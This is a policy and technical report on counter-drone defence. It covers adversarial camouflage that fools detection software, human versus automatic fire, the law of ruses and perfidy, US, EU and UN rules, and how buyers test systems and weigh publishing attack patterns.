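A counter-drone system can let an attacker through or bring down something that was not attacking. Better sensors reduce both errors, but with existing equipment, reducing one usually means accepting more of the other. Law and military policy limit how commanders make that trade-off.

### Two errors with different victims

A missed attacker harms the people the defence protects, such as a vehicle's crew or a city's residents. Shooting at the wrong object can harm people who have no part in the fight. Losing a friendly drone is mostly a financial loss, but the object could also be an ambulance helicopter or an airliner. In either case, falling wreckage can kill people on the ground.

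A simple calculation shows why different places need different rules. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, M the harm a missed attacker would do, and W the harm of a wrong shot. Firing does less expected harm than holding back if:

(1 − p) × W < p × M, or p > W / (W + M)

Over a trench where no crewed aircraft fly, a wrong shot might do a quarter as much harm as a missed attacker, so a soldier should fire at anything with more than a 20% chance of being hostile. Near an airport, a wrong shot might do 99 times as much harm as a missed attacker, so the chance would have to be more than 99%.

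The only direct effect of an adversarial pattern that hides a drone is that defenders miss more attackers. The pattern can also lead them to shoot at friendly or civil aircraft, but only indirectly, through the way commanders respond. Suppose 100 unidentified aircraft approach a base, of which 20 are hostile drones and 80 are friendly or civil. The software labels 90% of the hostile drones and 2% of the other aircraft as hostile, and the base fires at everything labelled hostile. It stops 18 attackers and hits one or two friendly or civil aircraft. If camouflage then cuts the software's recognition rate for hostile drones to 40%, 12 attackers get through instead of two.

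The commander may respond by lowering the threshold. Suppose this brings recognition back to 80% but also makes the software label 10% of the friendly and civil aircraft as hostile. The base now stops 16 attackers but also hits eight friendly or civil aircraft, none of which carried any camouflage.

Camouflage also encourages automation because it can delay recognition. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the software recognises it only at 300 m, 11 seconds remain, and a commander may decide there is no time to ask anyone for approval.

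Recent Pentagon policy adds to the pressure. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. Anyone who rejects a request to use it must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version with instructions for officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

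The memo mainly speeds up equipment approvals and does not change the rules for using that equipment, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an article in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer that appears to be the Pentagon's own release. Still, officials have a reason to refuse less often if they know that every refusal goes on record.

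### What a person adds

One safeguard is to require a person to approve every shot. This protects against camouflage if the person isn't fooled by the pattern, has time to look, and doesn't simply accept the software's output.

People probably see through many patterns, as Humphreys told RFE/RL about the striped trucks. But nobody has tested this with patterned drones, and an operator who sees a drone as only four pixels is guessing, with or without a pattern. A drone built to look like a harmless aircraft can also fool people.

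Soldiers often have little time to decide whether to fire. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry. The Patriot uses radar, so the aircraft's paint was not a factor, but the case shows that a person can approve a wrong shot when a machine classifies the target and sets the time limit.

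Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the same point to a US congressional commission in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

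The most serious weakness is that nobody reviews a drone the system never flagged, because a missed drone produces no box, alarm or request for approval. The operator may have the picture on a screen, but has little reason to look closely without a box. The right to veto shots can prevent wrong ones, but it doesn't help when the software never proposes a shot.

Human approval can still help indirectly, by reducing the number of wrong shots at a low threshold. In the example, the lower threshold led the base to fire at 16 attackers and eight other aircraft. Suppose a person checks each of these 24 targets before the base fires, and approves 95% of the attackers but only 10% of the other aircraft. The base then stops about 15 attackers and on average hits fewer than one of the others. This is much better than the software does alone at either threshold once the drones are camouflaged, but it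 depends on the person having time to look properly. If a rushed operator approves everything, the base again fires at all eight other aircraft.

When the camera software misses a drone even at the low threshold, the remedy is still for a person to check the radar tracks that the software rejected. A mobile unit with only one passive sensor has no radar tracks to check.

### The case for automatic fire

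Against fast or massed drones, requiring human approval can be more dangerous than not requiring it, because the delay endangers the people the system is meant to protect. If an operator needs 10 seconds to judge each object and 20 drones arrive within a minute, judging them all takes 200 seconds of attention, so the unit needs four operators doing nothing else. A jet-powered Geran flying at 100 m a second covers a kilometre in the 10 seconds it takes to judge it.

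Automatic defence is also not new. Ships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves since around 1980, because a crew could not react in time. A drone has nobody on board, so shooting one down kills no one in the air. In airspace that the defender has closed to its own aircraft, even most of the mistaken shots would hit birds. Human operators tire, lose concentration and panic, so a fair comparison would measure an automatic system against how they actually perform, including late at night.

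*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revised US military targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 but did not release. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

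Camouflage makes automatic fire less attractive in one respect, because without an operator nobody can correct the detector's error, and other interceptors with the same software will probably repeat it. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, warned at the September hearing that it can be hard to work out afterwards why a complex AI system made a recommendation.

A defence can limit automatic fire to a small area, a short period, or objects too small and slow to be crewed aircraft. For a vehicle under attack by small drones, the case for automatic fire seems stronger to most soldiers, and reasonably so, because the crew's survival depends on a few seconds. At an airport, human approval is worth the delay because radar usually gives more warning and the wrong shot could be a disaster. Neither automatic fire nor human approval stops a drone that no sensor has flagged.

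### Lawful camouflage and unlawful disguise

The main treaty text on deception in war is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The older Hague Regulations, which do bind the United States, prohibit killing or wounding an enemy treacherously.

Article 37 separates lawful ruses from unlawful perfidy. A ruse misleads an enemy or tempts the enemy to act recklessly, without breaking any other rule or exploiting the protection that the law gives to certain people and things. The article names camouflage and decoys as examples. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles someone to protection, or obliges the enemy to grant it, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. The article prohibits killing,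 injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy.

Painting a drone so that software misses it is therefore a lawful ruse, whether or not the pattern was computed to defeat a detector. The paint hides a weapon without making it look like something the laws of war protect from attack. A pattern that made the software label the drone as a bird would be lawful for the same reason, since birds have no such protection. Black paint and dummy missiles are also lawful.

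An attacker who makes a drone look like a medical helicopter or a civil airliner exploits the defender's legal duty to hold fire. If the drone kills or injures an enemy, this is perfidy. If it destroys only an empty fuel tank, Article 37 does not strictly apply, because its prohibition covers killing, injuring and capturing. Displaying a false red cross would still be unlawful under Article 38, which prohibits misuse of that emblem.

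Article 39 bars a party to an armed conflict from ever using a neutral country's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms. It also bars using the enemy's while attacking, or to shield or assist military operations. A Russian drone attacking with Ukrainian insignia on its wings would break this rule. The article doesn't mention the shape of an aircraft, so using a drone that merely resembles one of the enemy's models is probably a lawful ruse.

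The drafters of Article 37 had no reason in 1977 to consider computed patterns. Such a pattern could make software label an attack drone as an airliner, even though any person looking at the picture would see a drone with odd paint. Article 37 concerns what an adversary is led "to believe", and here no person believes anything false until the software reports it. One could therefore argue that the pattern is only a technical trick.

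Camouflage that makes detection software label a drone "airliner" is probably perfidy if the designers intended the false label and the attack kills someone. The defender relies on the software to recognise protected aircraft, and the attacker exploits that protection, as with a false red cross. The practical danger is also the same, because defenders who can't trust the label "airliner" may start to ignore it. This is an interpretation, and the question is not settled.

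### Checking weapons and checking targets

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies during development as well as when a military acquires or adopts the weapon. The Protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure or require anyone to publish the result.

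An adversarial pattern painted on a drone could count as a new method of warfare and therefore need legal review. A careful review would check what label the pattern causes a detector to assign, because hiding a drone is lawful but making it pass for a civil aircraft may not be.

The defender's weapon raises harder legal questions. Lawyers reviewing an automated interceptor need to know how often it would attack the wrong aircraft under realistic conditions, and that rate changes whenever somebody retrains the detector or lowers its threshold. The Protocol does not specify how large a change makes a weapon "new". Requiring a full review of every update to counter a new pattern would give a considerable advantage to attackers, who only need to repaint their drones. But if no update needed a full review, the weapon in use might soon have little in common with the one the lawyers reviewed. The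 Pentagon's September memo sets a goal of completing legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within about 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Under the memo, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, do not need extensive review. This exemption would presumably cover a camera that only feeds an operator's screen, but not one that triggers a gun, because that camera is part of a weapon.

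Article 57 applies to each shot, including those fired by defenders, because the Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence used in defence. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means that minimise harm to civilians, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A separate paragraph requires reasonable precautions during air operations to avoid civilian deaths and damage.

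What is feasible depends on the situation, so a crew with five seconds has to do less than one with two minutes. But a commander who lowers the software's threshold because of camouflage knows that it will mislabel more aircraft. This makes it more important to check whether the object is sending an aircraft's identification signal, how fast it is flying, or whether it matches a filed flight plan. A computer can make these checks in a fraction of a second, so even an automated system can usually perform them. Over a city, the commander also has to consider where the wreckage will fall.

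### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the quoted phrase has no formal definition, and the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the situation.

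The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. It counts as operator-supervised if a person can intervene and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three again before its first operational use, but the directive exempts several kinds. Applied to counter-drone weapons, the rules would probably work as follows:

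| Weapon | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone that an operator assigns to one target and a camera guides at the end | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Gun on a crewed vehicle that fires at incoming drones by itself while a person watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required if it defends against urgent or massed attacks on the vehicle |
| Interceptor that patrols a wide area and picks its own targets, with no particular site or vehicle to defend | Autonomous | Required twice |

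A system like ForceField, which triggers its weapon automatically under human supervision, would belong in the second row if US forces bought it. ForceField's maker, Axon Vision, already has a US customer for counter-drone technology. In January 2026 it announced an order worth about $350,000 from the defence company Leonardo DRS, according to Siegel.

Several of the directive's provisions cover adversarial camouflage, though not by name. Its definition of failure includes losses of function caused by decoys and "other enemy countermeasures", so a detector that misses a drone because of its camouflage has failed under that definition. Weapons that use AI must also be resilient against adversarial attacks. A weapon that went through senior approval needs it again if the expected countermeasures change substantially, but this rule doesn't affect weapons exempt from that approval, which include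 most of the counter-drone systems for which camouflage matters.

The directive also treats wrong shots and missed attackers differently. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements, meaning force against the wrong people or objects, to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". Missed attackers therefore count only as part of the mission. This priority is sensible for most weapons, but a commander could fairly object that for a purely defensive one, a missed attacker is the failure most likely to kill somebody.

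The 2023 text may be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive in mid-September. The directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and having one could help it keep up with changing countermeasures.

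A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect US and allied forces if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. This concern applies directly to counter-drone weapons because friendly forces are among the most likely victims of a mistaken shot.

A Senate committee wants to write much of the existing policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft defence bill the committee finished on 10 June would require ways to intervene and take manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a central register of failures and near misses, which would usefully balance Hegseth's list of delays by recording wrong shots too.

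Written rules may not change much by themselves. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, questioned officials on 10 military AI projects for a report in October 2026. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, the Pentagon could take a long time to notice that a detector had begun to miss drones with new paint. But the sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

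### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

In September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, counted more than 70 countries willing to negotiate based on the group's text. The decision was left to a review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November.

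The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, but did not commit anyone to a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

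Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

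Even a strong treaty might still allow most counter-drone systems. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A gun that shoots only at drones does not target people, but it is less clear that the gun is predictable if a coat of paint can change what its software detects. Camouflage that hides a drone from the detector makes the weapon less effective but no more dangerous to civilians, so it gives little reason for a ban. There would be much more reason for one if the detector started mistaking crewed aircraft for drones.

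### The EU AI Act at civil sites

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters because companies often sell similar counter-drone cameras to armies and airports. The Act does not cover a version for an air force base, but it applies if the same software is used at a power station or if a police force borrows a military system for a public event.

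Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples. A computed pattern on a drone fits that description well. Random or unusual paint may not, but the article also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

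These duties apply only if the counter-drone camera counts as high-risk. The Act doesn't mention counter-drone systems, so the following table is an interpretation of its categories and not an official classification.

| Site | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Military base | Excluded |
| Power station or waterworks | High-risk if the camera is a safety component in operating the supply |
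| Airport | Depends mainly on EU rules for aviation security equipment |
| Stadium or prison | Probably not high-risk |

The case is strongest for the power station. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. An explanatory recital describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's safety. A camera that detects attacking drones seems to fit that description, although a supplier could argue that it guards the site and plays no part in operating the electricity supply.

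Annex III of the AI Act includes road traffic but not air traffic. Airport security equipment comes under a separate EU regulation, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for that equipment. Article 15 would therefore apply to an airport's counter-drone camera only through those rules, if at all. This is odd because airports are the civil sites where drones have caused the most disruption.

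High-risk systems must also allow effective human oversight under Article 14. The people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This applies to an operator who assumes there is no drone because the system shows none, but awareness alone won't help the operator work out where to look for a drone the system missed.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as the power station, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act as adopted also largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly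 afterwards. A camera system that a utility installs in 2026 might therefore not have to meet Article 15 for years.

### Who may disable a drone in the United States

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Jamming its radio link or taking control of it can break other laws. Only bodies with a specific exemption may do any of this.

The Pentagon has such an exemption for certain military facilities and assets, and the Department of Energy has one for certain nuclear sites. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had theirs since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*. Local police had none until recently, so they depended on federal teams.

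The SAFER SKIES Act, which Trump signed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison authorities. Trained officials may detect, track, disable or seize a drone that poses a credible threat to people, major events, critical infrastructure or prisons, according to the FCC, the federal communications regulator. The act exempts these authorities from the Wiretap Act and from the statute against destroying aircraft, as Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) explains. Before using the powers, they must meet federal training and certification requirements, which the two departments set out in an interim rule in July 2026.

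The FCC issued measures on counter-drone equipment in July, and the wireless industry association CTIA has asked it to reconsider four of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports CTIA's argument that one ruling conflicts with the FCC's earlier interpretation of jamming, and that the staff offices that issued it may have exceeded their authority. Phone companies have an interest in the dispute because a jammer aimed at a drone can also disrupt other radio users.

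Private companies, including stadium owners and most airport operators, still may not disable drones themselves. They can watch for drones, and according to a 2020 advisory from four federal agencies, radar, cameras and microphones are less likely to break surveillance laws than equipment that reads a drone's radio signals. If a stadium's camera software flags a drone, the operator has to call the police or a federal team, and somebody with the right certificate has to be close enough to act.

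## How such systems are tested and bought, and what researchers publish

A vendor can give a true accuracy figure and still mislead a buyer. Suppose a vendor flies a drone past its camera 1,000 times and the software detects it 970 times, or 97%. If 950 of those passes were within 200 m and the software detected the drone on all of them, it detected the drone on only 20 of the 50 more distant passes, or 40%. For a buyer who needs warning at 500 m, the 40% figure is the relevant one.

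### What a buyer should ask

The buyer needs separate results for each distance, background and kind of weather, with the number of passes behind each figure. A result from only five passes in fog, for example, is very weak evidence.

Vendors should state false alarms per day at a site like the buyer's, because a false-alarm percentage depends on how many birds the testers happened to include. Even if a system runs for n days without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n per day, with 95% confidence. Ten days without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of two a week. Supporting a claim of less than one a month would take about 90 days without a false alarm, preferably including a bird migration.

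The buyer should also bring a drone that the vendor has never seen, preferably a home-built one.

Finally, buyers should ask how long an update takes, from the first missed drone to new software running at the site. The contract should specify who collects and labels the images, who checks the new version, and whether the buyer may retrain the detector without the vendor.

### A test with repainted and adversarial drones

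A buyer could make the flight test that is missing from the research part of an acceptance test. It might run as follows:

1. The buyer's testers choose one model of drone and prepare it in four finishes: unaltered, repainted without any computation, and two adversarial patterns. They make one pattern using a public detector and the other using a copy of the vendor's software.
2. They match the repainted drones to the patterned ones in overall brightness. Some get a plain colour and others a random pattern.
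3. They fly the finishes in random order on the same routes, so that a change in the light doesn't affect one finish more than another. The vendor fixes the threshold beforehand and doesn't know which finish is coming.
4. They record whether the camera software found the drone in time to respond, and whether the whole system raised an alarm.

The table shows invented results for 100 passes with each finish at one distance. The system has a radar that finds 90% of drones, and either sensor can raise the alarm.

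| Drone's surface | Found by the camera software | Alarm from the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92 | 99 |
| Repainted | 78 | 98 |
| Adversarial, made with a public detector | 72 | 97 |
| Adversarial, made with the vendor's software | 61 | 96 |

The strongest pattern reduced the camera's detections by 31. Repainting alone reduced them by 14, so optimisation accounts for the other 17. Without testing repainted drones, the buyer would attribute the whole loss to the computed pattern and might pay for the wrong repair. Anyone with ordinary paint could cause the first 14 misses, and the vendor can reduce them by training on more varied finishes. The other 17 depend largely on the attacker having the system's software. An attacker with only a public detector caused 6 more misses than ordinary paint did.

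These differences are uncertain even after 400 passes. If the passes are independent, the 95% range for the difference of 17 is roughly 4 to 30. The range for the difference of 6 is about −6 to 18, so the public detector may not have helped the attacker at all. Halving the ranges would take four times as many passes.

The last column barely changes because the radar is working, so the testers should repeat some passes with the radar switched off or its view blocked.

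A second round tests the vendor's update. The testers give the vendor half the recordings and time how long it takes until the new software is running at the site, still finds unaltered drones and raises no more false alarms than before. They then design new patterns to fool the new version. If it finds 90 of 100 drones with the old pattern but only 63 with a new one, the vendor has only trained it to recognise the old pattern.

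With three distances, the first round takes 1,200 passes. At five minutes each, that is 100 hours of flying in one kind of weather, far more than a police force or a small airport can manage. Central test programmes are better placed to run these tests.

### What official programmes require

As of early December 2026, no official counter-drone programme appears to have publicly required tests with adversarial targets. The programmes have mostly worked on more basic problems, such as getting different testers to measure the same things and different systems to exchange data.

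Joint Interagency Task Force 401 issued common test guidelines in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026) reported that the guidelines were not public at first, but that a summary described repeatable tests, so that data would no longer end up in "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality". The task force then released a full unclassified version, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced in *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* (2026). The announcements don't mention altered drones, so buyers would need to read the criteria to learn whether they cover such drones.

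The task force's standards were first used in May at Project Flytrap 5.0, an Army exercise in Lithuania unrelated to the *FlyTrap* study. More than 20 systems took part. Scher (2026), in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, writes that a technical team collected performance data for all the services and partner agencies to use.

Those data are meant to guide purchases. The task force runs an online marketplace, which opened in February 2026 and soon listed more than 1,600 items, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Drone Task Force Debuts Marketplace for Counter-UAS*. An upgrade announced in August lets buyers filter products by mission and review test results, as Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Upgrades Counter-Drone Marketplace, Links It to FMS Fast Lane*. Under one published condition for entry, systems will have to follow a data standard agreed with Britain,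 according to the U.S. Army's *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*. The standard helps cameras pass detections to other equipment but doesn't help them detect drones.

Public test reports often leave out the figures a buyer needs. UAS Magazine's *JIATF-401 validates next-generation counter-drone technology at Yuma* says in its summary that a system called SkyValor "demonstrated the ability to detect, track, identify and defeat" small drones. That sentence doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so it would be true whether the system succeeded once in ten attempts or all ten times.

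Vincent (2026) reports in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* that Brigadier General Ross, the task force's director, told buyers in November 2026 to begin by asking, "What is my threat?" This is good advice for camouflage too. A prison that wants to stop smugglers has less reason to pay for an adversarial test than an army whose enemy can capture its equipment. Five US departments have also signed an unpublished memorandum on reviewing counter-drone systems, which should eventually produce a list of approved technologies. An official of the Federal Aviation Administration described the reviews as safety risk assessments, so a system's place on the list may be little indication of how well its camera finds altered drones.

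NATO held its main technical exercise of 2026 in the Netherlands in May, with about 300 participants and more than 60 commercial systems. The criteria in NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) include track stability and identification performance, both of which a camouflage pattern could worsen. The announcement describes the planned test drones as "representative" threats and mentions no altered ones. Some credentials from the exercise cover connections between systems. For example, Airwayz (2026), a software company, received a certificate for connecting with 46 other nodes. Systems that worked well together could go on to a more operational exercise in Latvia in August.

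The US Air Force's innovation arm, AFWERX, expanded a contract with the company Base Operations by up to $2 million through early 2028, according to Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*. The company's prototype uses telemetry and flight patterns to compare drone sightings from many bases and recommends which ones deserve a closer look. Paint can't mislead it directly, but its data won't include a drone that no sensor reported. It might help expose camouflage if it also received radar tracks that cameras had failed to confirm, because a cluster of similar unconfirmed tracks at several bases would be suspicious. Nothing suggests that anyone has planned this use.

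The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has supplied a vocabulary for such tests. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the damage. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), describes the aim as a common language to inform standards and practice guides. The taxonomy covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which a contract needs to specify, though it doesn't require anyone to run a test. A buyer could write that the attacker wants the detector to miss the drone, controls only the drone's surface, and has access to a public detector but not the vendor's.

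General Pentagon guidance comes closer to a requirement. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) lists adversarial testing among its methods, though the term covers much more than painted targets. ExecutiveGov reports that a newer Pentagon manual formalises adversarial testing for computer networks. A similar rule for cameras would fit the existing policy that AI weapons must resist adversarial attacks.

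Test organisers also have to decide who chooses the target drones. The Government of Canada, in its *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template*, asks each company to list the types and numbers it would like to face. That is reasonable for a trial meant to help developers, but a company has little reason to request a drone its software is likely to miss. In Europe, a draft test method from the standards bodies CEN-CENELEC has a section on specifying the test drone, and adding surface finish to it would be a small change.

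### The dispute over publication

*FlyTrap*, the study in which a printed object drew camera-guided drones towards the person carrying it, shows why publication is difficult. The researchers' own examples include a stalking victim who could use the weakness to bring down a drone and a smuggler who could use it to escape a border patrol. Flaherty writes in *Adversarial umbrella UAV attack* that the researchers told the manufacturers of the three commercial drones about the weakness and presented their work at a security conference. He gives no date for the warning and reports no repair.

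The best argument for open publication is that defenders can't repair a weakness they haven't measured, and vendors have little reason to measure it for them. Publication also lets readers find mistakes, such as the duplicated results and the misleading 100% success rate in the Turin thesis. Defences need the same scrutiny, since several that looked strong failed once other researchers designed attacks against them. A capable military gains little from any one paper because the basic method has been public since 2017.

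Opponents of full release can argue that one person can copy a finished pattern in minutes, while every operator of a vulnerable system has to obtain, check and install an update. The people most likely to benefit from release are those who couldn't have made the pattern themselves. Michael Torphy, who runs the FBI's drone programme, has warned that enemies can already make weapons "very cheaply with knowledge that's very publicly available", as Vincent (2026) reports in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*. Torphy was talking about drones in general, but the concern also applies to ready-made camouflage.

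| Practice | Benefit to defenders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release of results, code and patterns | Anyone can repeat the test and try a repair | Unskilled attackers get a finished product |
| Delayed release | Manufacturers can retrain their detectors first | The researchers may not know whom to warn |
| Sharing only with defenders | Operators learn the details while most attackers don't | Outsiders can't find mistakes, and some defenders are left out |

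Delaying publication was workable for *FlyTrap* because the researchers had bought the drones and knew who made them. Someone who finds a pattern that hides drones from YOLO would have to warn every company that builds on YOLO, including military suppliers that don't say what they use. Delay also helps less than it does with ordinary software, because a detector retrained on one pattern may still miss a drone carrying a different one, while a patch can permanently fix a programming error.

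The task force's marketplace shares only with defenders, because users need a government-issued smart card to get in. This suits test results for equipment in service, but it presumably shuts out most private site owners, as well as university researchers who might notice that a test lacked a control.

Releasing a study in parts seems better than any of these practices alone. Researchers could immediately publish the size of the effect, the controls, the test design and the defences, which buyers and other researchers need most. They could share finished patterns, and code tuned to drone detectors, only with vetted testers. Independent researchers would have to ask for access to repeat the experiment exactly. This is a real drawback, and it would outweigh the benefits if vetting took years or only vendors passed it.

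### Why secrecy helps only in part

Keeping a deployed detector secret makes it harder to attack. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the US Air Force would have to rely on cyber defences to stop attackers from accessing its data or querying its models. An attacker who can query a model, by submitting images and seeing its answers, can improve a pattern by trial and error. A vendor who hands out demonstration software gives attackers that opportunity.

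But patterns can transfer to detectors that the attacker has never seen. In the ARMOR study, a pattern made using only a public version of the detector lowered the average score for cars below the usual threshold. Xie and colleagues relied on transfer to mislead commercial drones.

Widely shared base models make it easier for camouflage designed against one detector to work on another. Companies usually build a detector by downloading a model already trained on a large public image collection, then training it further on pictures of drones. Many of the early filters often stay close to the originals, which an attacker can also download. If both sides also use the public drone image collections, the attacker's substitute may resemble the real detector quite closely. Even if a vendor keeps its final weights secret, a buyer should ask which base model and public images the vendor used.

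Secrecy can also end suddenly, because an interceptor that misses its target may land with its computer intact. The threat model of Xie and colleagues includes an attacker who identifies a drone and reverse-engineers its software. If one launch in 1,000 gave the enemy a usable copy of the detector, the chance that the enemy had at least one copy would be 63% after 1,000 launches (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 95% after 3,000. The risk per launch is much lower over a defended city, where wreckage falls on friendly ground, than near the front. Encryption makes the detector harder to extract, but the interceptor has to decrypt it before using it.

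An army can use different detectors in its interceptors and at its fixed sites, so that a captured interceptor reveals less about the rest of the defence. The detectors would need different base models and training images, and testers would have to fly the full set of test passes for each one.
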